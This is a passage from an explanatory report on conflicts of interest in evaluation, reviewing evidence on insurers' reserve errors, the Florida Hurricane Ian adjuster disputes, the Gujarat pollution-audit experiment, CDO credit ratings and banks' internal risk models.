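Eckles, Halek and colleagues (2011), in *Earnings Smoothing, Executive Compensation, and Corporate Governance*, also found that managers with larger bonuses tended to over-reserve, which would be expected if many of the largest bonuses had hit a cap. The evidence on shares is less consistent. Eckles and Halek found that managers who exercised stock options under-reserved, which raises reported profit and perhaps the share price when they sell, but in the 2011 study managers who received larger stock awards over-reserved. Both could be true, since managers may prefer a low share price before they receive shares and a high one before they sell, but neither result confirms that explanation. Browne, Ma and Wang, whose work Eastman reviews, linked under-reserving to pay that depends on the share price but found no link with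 bonuses.

Eastman used pay records that insurers filed in Nebraska for 2003 to 2005 to test whether the link between bonuses and reserve management depends on who owns the company. He found evidence of a link in companies owned by shareholders but not in mutual insurers, which are owned by their policyholders. Among shareholder-owned companies not listed on a stock exchange, a larger share of pay in bonuses was associated with over-reserving when he looked at all top executives, but with under-reserving when he looked only at chief executives.

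It isn't clear why mutual insurers should differ. Their bonuses may depend less on profit, but Eastman cites surveys in which about 80% of mutuals had an incentive plan, most commonly based on profit or net income. He could also have missed a modest effect, because mutuals were only 17% of US insurers in 2005 and he had three years of data.

### Taxes, prices, ratings and capital

Insurers have reasons to report high or low reserves regardless of how their managers are paid. The simplest is tax. An insurer that over-reserves by $10 million and pays tax at 21% can delay up to $2.1 million of tax until it releases the excess. Grace and Leverty (2012), in *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error*, found that insurers raised reserves for tax purposes and also where regulators held prices down, since high expected claims help to justify a higher price.

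The result on price regulation is less convincing than it looks, because Nelson had predicted the opposite in 2000. She argued that insurers under strict price regulation would under-reserve to convince regulators that low prices were enough. Eastman reports that Nelson found evidence for this, while Grace and Leverty later found over-reserving after accounting for more of the other incentives. Their analysis is more complete, but over-reserving is weak support for the theory if the same incentive could also explain under-reserving.

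Credit-style ratings give a clearer prediction of which way the error goes. A.M. Best grades insurers on their ability to pay claims, and many corporate customers won't buy from an insurer rated below A-. An insurer below that grade has a strong reason to look more profitable, while one above it has little reason to look worse. Eastman tested this on insurers that earned more than 60% of their premiums from commercial customers. For each step below A-, under-reserving increased by about 1.2% of the insurer's total assets. He found no clear effect above A-.

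For an insurer with $1 billion in assets, 1.2% is $12 million, which could be a large part of a year's profit. But the rating and the other factors in Eastman's model together explained only about 6% of the variation in these insurers' errors. The rest could be honest mistakes, bad luck or incentives he didn't measure. So the incentive seems to shift the average error noticeably, but knowing that an insurer has it helps little in judging whether that insurer's estimate is wrong.

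Insurers, like banks, have to meet capital rules, which can affect both the total of an insurer's reserves and how it divides them. The tax authority discounts reserves by different amounts depending on the type of insurance and the year of the loss, while the capital rules distinguish only between types of insurance. In *Strategic Reserve Management in Property & Casualty Insurance* (KeAi, 2025), Jing Rong Goh, Shinichi Kamiya and Pingyi Lou predicted that insurers trying to save tax would shift reserves between both types and years, and that those trying to improve their capital ratio would shift them between types. They report that both incentives affected the level and composition of reserve errors.

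This evidence fits managers deliberately adjusting reserves better than it fits unnoticed bias. Hoping for a good year may lead a manager to sincerely expect fewer claims, but it does not easily explain why reserve errors would vary across types of insurance in line with the tax authority's discount factors.

### Actuaries who are also company officers

Each US property and casualty insurer has an *appointed actuary*, who gives a formal opinion on its reserves. Some appointed actuaries work for outside firms and others are employees of the insurer. Some of these employees are also officers, who help run the company and usually have more of their pay tied to its performance. In *Actuarial Independence and Managerial Discretion*, Kamiya and Milidonis (2018) identified by hand which in-house actuaries were officers, then compared the reserve errors of their insurers with those of insurers whose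 in-house actuaries were not officers, using data from 2007 to 2014.

The average five-year error was 1.02 where the actuary was an officer and 2.19 where the actuary was not. These figures are presumably percentages of the insurer's total assets, the usual scale in this research. If so, an insurer with $1 billion in assets over-reserved by an average of about $10 million with an officer as actuary and about $22 million without one. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.01).

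Both groups overstated their claims on average, so insurers whose actuary was an officer did not generally hide losses. Their average error was closer to zero, but that doesn't mean their estimates were more accurate, because errors of +5 and -5 also average zero. They had fewer errors of exactly zero and more cases of under-reserving. The difference between the groups was also associated with incentives to save tax and manage profits, so Kamiya and Milidonis conclude that managers' interests outweighed the actuaries' independence.

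The over-reserving in both groups may be deliberate caution, since an insurer that reserves too little can run out of money. Claims may also have cost less in this period than almost everyone expected. Comparing the groups over the same years helps to remove the effect of such surprises, but the actuaries were not assigned to the groups at random. Insurers that make their actuary an officer may differ from the others in size, in the risks they cover or in how much they need to show a profit. A better test would follow the same insurers as their actuaries gained or lost officer positions.

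Research on outside checks suggests that independence helps most when the checker understands reserves. Eastman reports that Gaver and Paterson found large audit firms less effective at reducing reserve errors when they relied on actuaries from outside the largest firms. In a later study, Gaver and Paterson found that auditors were stricter with insurers that provided much of the auditors' income when those insurers were financially weak. This supports the view that reputation and liability restrain evaluators, at least where a client's collapse would expose a bad audit.

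### Mistake or manipulation?

Financially weak insurers tend to under-reserve, and some researchers have interpreted this as an attempt to hide their weakness from regulators. US regulators screened insurers with about a dozen financial ratios and looked more closely at any company with four or more outside the usual range. In 1992 Petroni found that insurers close to that threshold tended to under-reserve, and Gaver and Paterson later found similar evidence.

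Grace and Leverty agree that weak insurers under-reserve more than others, but doubt that these insurers do so to avoid the regulator. As Eastman explains, under-reserving improves eight of the twelve ratios. A weak insurer that under-reserves for any reason will therefore have fewer violations and look as if it had aimed to stay below the limit, even if it was trying to impress investors or customers instead.

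It might also have made an honest mistake. Suppose an insurer sincerely expects $80 million in claims and sets its prices accordingly, but the claims cost $100 million. It will have reserved too little, and its low prices will also have weakened it financially. The low estimate would then be the cause of the weakness rather than a result of it, as in the manipulation theory. To tell manipulation from honest error, researchers could look at insurers that lost money for an unrelated reason, such as a fall in the value of their investments, and check whether the reserves they set afterwards were too low.

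Grace and Leverty also found that many earlier conclusions depended on how researchers defined the reserve error. Suppose an insurer first estimated its claims at $100 million, and five years later it has paid $80 million and expects to pay another $15 million. The first estimate was $5 million above the revised estimate of $95 million, but $20 million above what the insurer has paid so far. Measuring the error against payments makes insurers with slow claims, such as long lawsuits over injuries, look especially cautious. If those insurers also face higher taxes or pay larger bonuses, a researcher could mistake slow payment for manipulation.

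### The dispute over Hurricane Ian claims

Reserves are an insurer's forecasts about thousands of claims. A related dispute in Florida concerns estimates of storm damage to particular houses. A *field adjuster* inspects the house and estimates the cost of repairs, and a *desk adjuster* at the insurer or a claims firm may revise the figure without visiting. Adjusters estimate past damage rather than risk, but like the people who set reserves, they work for a company that gains from a lower number.

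Hurricane Ian hit Florida in September 2022. Later that year three freelance field adjusters, Ben Mandell, Jordan Lee and Mark Vinson, told a committee of the state's House of Representatives that insurers had cut the adjusters' estimates but left the adjusters' names on the revised reports. *A Year After Florida Adjusters Dropped a Bomb, They’ve Heard Little* (Rabb, 2023) describes one of Mandell's cases. He had estimated $40,468 for one house, but the insurer sent the homeowner an estimate of $2,658. The revision cut the amount for roof damage by 97% and removed cleaning, drywall and painting.

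The documents show a 93% cut but don't prove that it was wrong. Insurance Journal examined Mandell's photographs and saw only a few missing shingles, what looked to an untrained eye like minor dents, and very little ceiling discolouration. Mandell replied that the roof would leak within months unless the insurer replaced most of it.

In Lee's best-known case, the damage was more obvious. The storm tore off about half of the metal roof of Jeffrey and Virginia Rapkin's house, and a neighbour filmed it. Lee estimated the damage at about $231,400, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida's Heritage Stock Price Drops After '60 Minutes' Report on Adjusters* (2024). A desk adjuster at the couple's insurer, Heritage Property & Casualty, reduced this to about $15,000 without consulting Lee. Online calculators suggest that replacing just the missing half of the roof could cost more than $18,000. Lee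 told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that 44 of his 46 estimates had been changed.

Heritage's chief executive, Ernie Garateix, called the accusation that the company had used altered reports to deceive customers "flat wrong". He said field adjusters always have to work with more senior colleagues on their estimates, and that some of Lee's had included swimming pool enclosures that the policies did not cover. Heritage reviewed about 10,000 Ian claims and said it had lowered 4,162 estimates, raised 2,583 and left about 3,311 unchanged. It blamed its old software for leaving desk adjusters' names off revised reports. Another insurer, Universal Property & Casualty, denied ever altering independent adjusters' reports, but a lawyer said one of its claims examiners had admitted under oath to a revision that left the field adjuster's name on the report.

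Heritage's figures confirm that revisions were common and that 62% of them were reductions. They don't show whether the reductions were fair, because they ignore the size of each change and count a cut of $200,000 the same as an increase of $50. Garateix also said that outside adjusters earn a percentage of the claims they write. If so, adjusters gain from high estimates, and even impartial reviewers would lower estimates more often than they raised them. Others in the industry blamed exaggerated claims and lawsuits, which had helped to bankrupt several Florida insurers.

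A damage estimate, unlike a forecast, can be backchecked. An independent adjuster could have inspected a random sample of the houses soon after the storm, without knowing either earlier estimate. None of the parties has reported doing this, and *60 Minutes* did not hire anyone to make a second estimate. The adjusters allege that some insurers have since begun sending one adjuster after another to a house until one gives a low enough figure, which would be evaluator shopping.

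The Florida Office of Insurance Regulation examined how Heritage handled Hurricane Ian claims, and in a *Consent Order* (2024) the company agreed to pay a $1 million fine. The regulator documented 70 cases in which Heritage did not pay or deny a claim within 90 days, and 66 follow-up communications that lacked the name and licence number of the adjuster sending them. The order makes no finding that Heritage improperly cut damage estimates. The regulator fined five insurers in all, according to Claims Journal's *Florida Office of Insurance Fines Heritage for Ian Claims Issues* (2024). A 2023 state law bars insurers from changing a field adjuster's report without fully explaining the changes to the policyholder.

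The adjusters also wanted criminal charges. In October 2025, Mandell and Vinson said that a senior state fraud investigator had told them, after almost three years of investigation, that charges were unlikely because the insurers might not have broken Florida's fraud laws. Claims Journal relied on the adjusters' account, because neither the investigator nor her department answered its questions. A prosecutor familiar with the matter thought the conclusion was probably right, because the contracts might make the estimate the insurer's property. Even if the insurers were allowed to change the estimates, that would not show whether the changed estimates were accurate.

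Several lawsuits are continuing. The Rapkins sued Heritage for breach of contract in 2023. Heritage sued Lee for defamation in the spring of 2025. Lee's lawyer described that suit to Claims Journal as an attack on every Floridian who relies on fair insurance practices after a disaster. Lee's *Counterclaim* (2025), filed that October, names Heritage, Garateix and the claims firm that had hired him. He says he lost work because of Heritage's statements. Mandell alleges that another insurer, Florida Peninsula, dismissed him in 2022 after he objected to changes in his reports, Claims Journal reported. If these allegations are true, adjusters had a financial reason to accept the cuts without objecting.

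The state's investigation records might help to settle some of this. The Rapkins, Lee and Mandell asked a court for more than 800 pages of them, and in March 2026 a judge ordered the state to hand over the pages in confidence. Heritage and two other insurers objected that the records contained trade secrets. On 4 November 2026 an appeals court blocked the release and sent the case back for the lower court to decide first whether they do (Rabb, 2026, *Florida Appeals Court Bars Release of 'Trade Secret' Info in Heritage Claims*).

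Three Texas homeowners made similar allegations about Hurricane Beryl claims in a federal lawsuit filed in August 2026 against the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association, the state's windstorm insurer of last resort (Romero, 2026, *Racketeering suit alleges TWIA hid cuts to Beryl claim estimates*). They say that reviewers cut their repair estimates by 44% to 66% and sent out the reduced estimates under the field adjusters' names. According to the complaint, the estimating software recorded a reviewer in Ohio reducing one figure from $26,235.85 to $10,111.03 in a single step. If the log is genuine, it could show who changed the estimate and when, but someone would still have to inspect the house to learn which figure was closer to the repair cost.

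## Whether it matters who picks and pays the evaluator: evidence from audits and ratings

In a two-year experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator, Duflo and colleagues took the choice of auditor away from the plants and had independent engineers repeat the auditors' measurements. Nobody has reported a similar check for the disputed houses in Florida.

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

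A 1996 court order required heavily polluting plants in Gujarat to file an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which had to visit in three seasons and measure air and water pollution. To prevent collusion, the court barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its licence for filing an inaccurate report.

Hardly anyone trusted the results. In 2005, a group of industrialists sued to end the scheme, complaining that the regulator had never done anything with the reports, according to Harvard Kennedy School (2016). The court kept the scheme. Prices also suggested that auditors were skipping work. A full audit cost about 40,000 rupees ($800 at the time) to carry out, but plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

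### What changed when plants lost control of their auditors

The experiment covered 473 plants in Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days later. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

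Late in the second year, the engineers also took readings at plants under the old system, where auditors had not been told of any checks. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants broke the legal limit for particulates, which include soot and dust, but the engineers found that 59% did.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
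| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The auditors' readings still clustered below the limit more than the engineers' did, which shows that some false reporting continued.

About 30% of plants filed no audit in a given year. The share was similar under both systems, and adjusting for the kinds of plant that filed barely changed the result on compliance. But Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants under the old system avoided filing, in which case the audits missed some of the worst pollution.

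About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which stood to lose the most from an honest report. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The size of the reduction is uncertain because several plants under the old system had extremely high readings, which account for part of it. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations and was only just statistically significant. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had records of violations.

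### Did the auditors know?

Readings can also bunch just below the limit because plants clean up just enough to pass, or because most plants narrowly meet it. In either case, the engineers' readings should also have bunched there, but they did not.

Some auditors also overstated pollution at clean plants. The engineers found more very low particulate readings than the auditors had reported, probably because auditors saved money by writing down a figure slightly under the limit instead of measuring. Sincere optimism about a client wouldn't explain these overstated readings, though it could explain understated ones.

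The same audit firms also reported differently under the two systems. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both. Over the whole experiment, a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system. Plants under the old system had chosen their auditors, so a firm's two groups of plants might have differed in how much they polluted. Comparing each report with the engineers' reading avoids this problem, and firms still appeared more accurate under the new system, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.12). Firms could also employ several teams, so they might have sent more careful people to the plants where engineers were checking.

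The incentive model predicts that reports improve as soon as auditors have a financial reason to be accurate, and this happened in Gujarat. Auditors under the new system reported more pollution from the first season, without new training or instruments, and the levels they reported rose again when the accuracy bonus began.

The skipped measurements and invented figures in Gujarat are strong evidence of deliberate misreporting, since an auditor can hardly fail to notice that a measurement never took place. They are much weaker evidence against unnoticed bias in other work. The agents who valued a company in the experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman had no instrument that would give them the right answer, so they could not simply go back and take a reading to earn a bonus. The improvement in Gujarat doesn't by itself favour either explanation, because the new system also removed the conflict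 of interest, as Bazerman and Loewenstein had recommended for unconscious bias. Some of the remaining false reports may have come from unnoticed bias, and others from bribes or from plants that ran their filters on the day of the audit.

### Why one change alone might have failed

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the four changes separately, and they also expected some of the changes to fail on their own. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable even with engineers checking the readings. If the researchers had raised the fee without any checks, auditors could have kept the extra money or passed it back to the plants.

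The higher fee alone does not explain the improvement well. Doing the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than skipping them, but the new system paid only about 21,000 more than the old one. An auditor who switched from inventing figures to measuring therefore earned less, on average. Auditors probably made the switch partly because they risked losing future work or a licence.

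There is some evidence on the checks and the bonus, though not from random assignment. When the bonus started, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, interrupting a steady decline. Late in the experiment, audit firms whose readings the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, apparently because they realised they could be checked there too. The data do not separate the effect of choosing the auditor from the effect of paying.

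Even so, the Gujarat experiment could detect a bias towards every paying client, because half of the plants had auditors they had neither chosen nor paid. The studies of fees in company audits would have missed such a bias.

### Two teams in one rating agency

Credit rating agencies made much more difficult judgements than Gujarat's auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis they rated *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs), pools of loans and bonds divided into slices. Investors in the top slice lose money only after the slices below it are wiped out, so the agencies often rated it AAA, their highest grade.

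That grade depends heavily on how likely the loans are to default together. Suppose a pool has 100 loans, each with a 10% chance of default. If the loans are independent, the chance that more than 20 default is below one in 1,000. If they all depend on the same housing market and default together, the chance that all 100 default is 10%.

Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the inputs that two teams at one of the three leading agencies used in the same model for 355 CDOs. The ratings team dealt with the banks that sold the CDOs and helped to bring in business, while the surveillance team monitored the CDOs afterwards. The surveillance reports used in the comparison were from within 180 days of the rating.

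The surveillance team assumed that loans were more likely to default together in 59% of the CDOs, and less likely in 39%. Its correlation figure was about 15% higher on average. It also graded the underlying assets at least one step worse in 37% of CDOs and at least one step better in 10%. These changes raised the share of a pool that might default in a very bad scenario from 32.5% to about 34.1%. Although the increase was small, about 20% of the CDOs had at least one AAA slice that failed the agency's own test for the grade under the surveillance team's figures. The agency seems not to have acted on this.

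Later downgrades suggest that the surveillance team was right about correlation. Each one-point increase in the gap between the two teams' correlation measures roughly doubled the odds of a worse downgrade. But the average gap was only 0.116, which implies odds about 9% higher. The teams' disagreement about the quality of the assets did not predict downgrades.

The correlation gap remained for pools that were already complete or nearly complete when the agency rated them, and for CDOs from before 2007, when the mortgage market began to collapse. This suggests that the gap did not arise only because the surveillance team worked later and had newer information. The gap was close to zero in the early years and grew from 2005 to 2007, which fits the prediction by Bolton and colleagues that agencies inflate ratings more in booms.

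Unlike the evidence from Gujarat, this comparison doesn't show that anyone knew the ratings were too high. The inputs left some room for judgement, and the two teams may not have shared all their information. An analyst who talked to the banks every day could have become sincerely optimistic.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often allowed a larger AAA slice than its main model supported. The agency made the biggest adjustments where the model allowed the smallest AAA slice, and CDOs with bigger adjustments suffered worse downgrades. This pattern is harder to explain as general optimism. The adjustments look as if analysts were working towards a size that the banks wanted.

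### When investors pay for the rating

Having investors pay for ratings might seem to be the cure if ratings are inflated because the rated company pays. According to *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia concluded that company payment does inflate corporate ratings, as did Strobl and Xia, who compared a company-paid agency with an investor-paid one. The paper also finds that, among companies with the same rating from Standard & Poor's (S&P), those that S&P overrated were riskier, a pattern that a mere difference of opinion between agencies would not produce.

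More recent evidence points the other way. In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compared three company-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Of the three, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. When a study compares one agency of each type, the result can therefore depend on which agencies the researcher picks.

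Investors may also want inflated ratings. Some must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so they gain from a bond that pays high interest but has a good rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Higher yields usually signal higher risk, so a cautious investor would want the opposite. This resembles the Murrie experiment, in which experts leaned towards whichever side had hired them.

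### What competition does

Competition should improve evaluations if customers want accurate ones, because they can leave an evaluator who misleads them. Drivers who take their car for an emissions test, however, usually want it to pass. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 US testing stations. Stations with more competitors passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

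Stations with many competitors may have had high pass rates only because they served areas with newer cars. The loss of customers at strict stations is better evidence of pressure, because it shows what those stations gave up by being strict. An inspector with no competitor nearby can fail a car and still expect its owner back next year.

Gujarat's auditors faced similar pressure on price. They could undercut one another by skipping measurements that the plants didn't want. But in a separate paper, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged more, so a few plants may have valued honest audits. Like DeAngelo, they expect better audits from a market with fewer, larger auditors, but add that, judging by recent US history, this isn't enough without oversight.

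Credit ratings are a good test of that warning because three agencies dominate the market. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* cites evidence that greater competition between agencies paid by the companies they rate made ratings more optimistic and less informative. This could happen because companies shop for the most lenient agency, or because agencies relax their standards to match a competitor.

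*Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found signs of ratings shopping. CDO slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, which is what we would expect if sellers published only the best rating they were offered. But more than 80% of the slices had ratings from two or three agencies, which left less room for shopping. In another sample, AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. Shopping alone doesn't explain this, but it could happen if each agency had raised its rating to match the other's. Agencies did make larger upward adjustments when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

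A second opinion therefore protects investors only if the second evaluator doesn't need the same customer's approval.

### What regulators did next

Duflo and colleagues note that in 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required companies to pay up front for ratings. Companies could still choose the agency, however. When Duflo and colleagues published their experiment in 2013, they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

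Gujarat then adopted much of the new system. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the experiment, reports that the regulator approved changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015. The scheme assigned auditors at random, fixed their fees in advance and had academic experts recheck their work. 3ie doesn't list an accuracy bonus among the changes.

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, found problems with the permanent scheme. Its *Other important issues* (2022) examined audits of 26 large plants from 2017 to 2019. Some of the audits' air pollution figures did not match the regulator's inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. Only six audits estimated the total amount of air pollution, and five of those did so incorrectly. The regulator also kept the audits from the public. The national auditor concluded that the scheme's purpose had been "defeated".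 But it did not say how large the mismatches were or which figures were right, so the review doesn't show whether auditors had gone back to making plants look clean. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the improvement might fade, for example if backcheckers began to collude with the auditors.

The US Environmental Protection Agency cited the experiment in guidance to regulators, and India's national clean air plan encouraged other states to copy Gujarat's scheme. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules for environmental auditors across India. One rule requires random assignment, but another allows auditors to accept work from a plant. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that plants will be able to hire auditors to check their own compliance.

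India's 2025 environment audit rules forbid auditors to have other financial ties to a plant. They also create an agency to monitor auditors, but its listed duties don't include repeating a set share of their readings. Such checks would need staff, and nearly half of the posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in March 2025. If an auditor and a government official disagree about a plant, the official's report prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the framework protects the government's discretion without correcting the auditors' incentives. The rules leave the size and method of payment to later guidelines, so a plant could still pay an auditor it did not choose.

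## Whether a firm's own risk models can be trusted: evidence from banks

Large banks may calculate many of their own risks, unlike Gujarat's plants, which had to bring in an outside auditor. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, allowed this for trading risks in 1996 and extended it to loans in Basel II, a framework it proposed in 2004. A bank that reports less risk has to hold less capital.

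Regulators accepted this conflict of interest because the older rules required as much capital for a loan to a weak company as for a loan to a strong one. Weak companies pay more interest, so a bank could earn more on the same capital by lending to them. Banks also know things that a standard formula leaves out, such as how promptly a borrower has paid in the past. If banks reported honestly, capital requirements based on their own estimates should match risk more closely.

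### From a risk estimate to a capital requirement

Banks estimate the *value-at-risk* of their trading portfolios. At the 99% level, this is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is an *exception*. *Backtesting* compares the number of exceptions with the number expected. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should average 63 × 0.01 = 0.63 exceptions a quarter, or about 2.5 a year.

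Under the 1996 rules, a bank multiplies its one-day figure by √10 to cover ten days, then by a number that starts at 3. A bank with a one-day value-at-risk of $50 million therefore needs about $474 million of capital for its trading risks. If it reports $40 million instead, it needs only $379 million. Too many exceptions bring a penalty:

| Exceptions in the past year | Zone | Multiplier | What the regulator does |
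|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | Nothing |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | Between 3 and 4 | Makes the bank show that its model is sound |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | May stop the bank from using its model |

If markets are stable and daily results follow a normal distribution, a bank that understates its value-at-risk by 20% will have about 8 exceptions a year and stay in the green zone only about one year in ten. Backtesting is therefore fairly good at catching an understatement of this size, although an honest bank will also leave the green zone about one year in nine.

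The extra capital is a weak punishment. Even with a multiplier of 4, the bank that reported $40 million would hold $506 million, only $32 million more than if it had reported honestly. A bank that understates its risk by more than 25% holds less capital than an honest one even at the highest multiplier. The stronger deterrents are closer scrutiny and the threat of losing the right to use the model.

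### Too cautious in calm years, too optimistic in the crisis

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counts exceptions at 16 large commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to the expected 0.63, but only because errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled out.

| Years | Average exceptions per bank per quarter | Compared with the expected 0.63 |
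|---|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 | One-seventh |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 | 2.4 times |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 | About a quarter |

If daily results followed a normal distribution, a bank with 0.09 exceptions a quarter would be overstating its value-at-risk by about 28%, and a bank with 1.52 would be understating it by about 15%. These figures are rough, because real markets have more extreme days and the crisis average combines very different banks, including UBS, which had 25 exceptions in one quarter. Still, in nine of the twelve years the average bank reported more trading risk than it had.

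The penalties may explain some of this caution. A bank in the green zone can avoid scrutiny by reporting a risk figure high enough to make a fifth exception unlikely. Begley and colleagues suggest this explanation but do not test it.

The crisis could also have caused the later understatement of risk without any dishonesty. Banks typically estimate future volatility from the past one to three years, so their figures lag when markets suddenly become more volatile. If volatility doubled and a previously accurate model had not caught up, a bank would have nearly 8 exceptions a quarter, five times the average for 2007–2009. To detect deliberate understatement, researchers have to explain why some banks had more exceptions than others in the same quarter.

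### Exceptions after a fall in capital

A bank that is short of capital gains the most from reporting a low risk figure. Begley and colleagues therefore tested whether exceptions increased after a bank's equity, the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders, fell relative to its assets. A bank in trouble may also take more risk, but that alone should not increase exceptions, because an accurate model would report a higher value-at-risk and losses would still exceed it on one day in 100.

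Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter. That is a large fall in equity, from roughly 6% of assets to 3.7%. They estimate that a bank in this position understated its value-at-risk by about 20%. This would usually have saved little capital, since the capital required for trading risk in 2008 averaged only 4.1% of these banks' core capital. A 20% cut in that requirement would have saved the average bank less than 1% of its core capital.

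A possible innocent explanation is that the banks least prepared for the crisis had both the worst models and the biggest losses, which reduced their equity. The result depends heavily on the crisis. When Begley and colleagues left out mid-2007 to the end of 2009, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero in the full comparison. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the same fall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. The incentive model predicts this pattern because new capital is hardest to raise in a crisis, but the pattern would also appear if some banks were simply unprepared.

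The penalty zones help separate these explanations. A bank that expects to stay in the green zone has more reason to avoid another exception than one that already expects to be in the yellow zone. But a bank with four recent exceptions probably has about as good a model as a bank with three, so a sudden jump in later exceptions between the two would suggest a difference in motive rather than skill.

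Banks with three or fewer exceptions in the past three quarters averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, while those with four to eight averaged 2.38. The gap was similar among banks closer to the boundary. Those with two or three past exceptions averaged 0.50, and those with four to seven averaged 2.48. Low equity also seemed to matter more on the yellow side of the boundary (p = 0.06). Begley and colleagues found no similar pattern when they moved the boundary to other points.

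Only 24 of the 445 observations were on the yellow side of the threshold. A bank with seven recent exceptions may also well have a worse model than a bank with two. The test strengthens the case that some banks deliberately understated their risk, but it can't identify which ones.

### Loans that the models made look safe

For loans, the main estimate is the *probability of default*, the chance that a borrower will fail to repay within a year. Researchers need records of many loans to check such estimates.

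Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, allowing banks to keep a standard approach or use their own risk models. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so a bank could have some loans under its own model and others under the standard approach until the model for them was approved. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used this staggered introduction to compare the two kinds of loan.

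Loans covered by the banks' own models had lower reported probabilities of default but defaulted more often, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute. An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports in its abstract that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates. If a bank predicted that 10 of 1,000 loans would default, 15 to 20 actually would.

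The portfolios that moved first to model-based capital rules may have differed from the rest, so Behn and colleagues also compared loans to the same firm in the same year. A firm's chance of default doesn't depend on which capital rule applies to its loan, yet banks reported a lower probability when the estimate came from their own model and determined how much capital they had to hold. The general pattern appeared in every year up to 2012, so the financial crisis doesn't fully explain it.

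Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer. This is the best evidence that lenders knew about the risk, but it doesn't show that everyone involved knew. Different people may set the interest rate and build the default model. A bank may also charge more for reasons other than the chance of default, such as poor collateral.

Behn and colleagues found that banks with more to gain from understating risk understated it more. Unnoticed bias might also produce this pattern, but it would have to affect the figures sent to the regulator and not the interest rates the banks charged. Deliberate adjustment is a simpler explanation. It also benefited the banks, since those that adopted their own models increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that kept the standard approach.

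### One loan, several estimates

Banks often share large loans, known as syndicated loans. Banks sharing a loan lend to the same borrower, so their estimates of its probability of default should be similar. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates that 15 banks gave US regulators for syndicated loans between 2010 and 2013.

Some banks' estimates were consistently lower than others'. One bank's averaged 25% below the median for the same loans, and another's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower estimates. A core capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with estimates 0.07 percentage points lower, which is a tenth of the 0.7% estimate for the median loan.

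Small changes in a bank's risk estimates can greatly reduce the capital it must hold. In an example by Plosser and Santos, lowering a borrower's probability of default from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the loan's *risk weight* from about 90% to 75%. The risk weight is the share of the loan that counts when regulators set capital. If a bank must hold capital equal to 10% of the weighted amount, a $100 million loan requires about $7.5 million of capital instead of $9 million.

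Plosser and Santos still found a link between low capital and optimistic risk estimates when they compared each bank with itself as its capital changed, so the link does not arise only because banks with less capital are more optimistic by temperament. It was even stronger for new loans where the reporting bank had led the deal and so had less freedom to stay out. This suggests that the link is not just a result of banks keeping a share only in loans they consider unusually safe.

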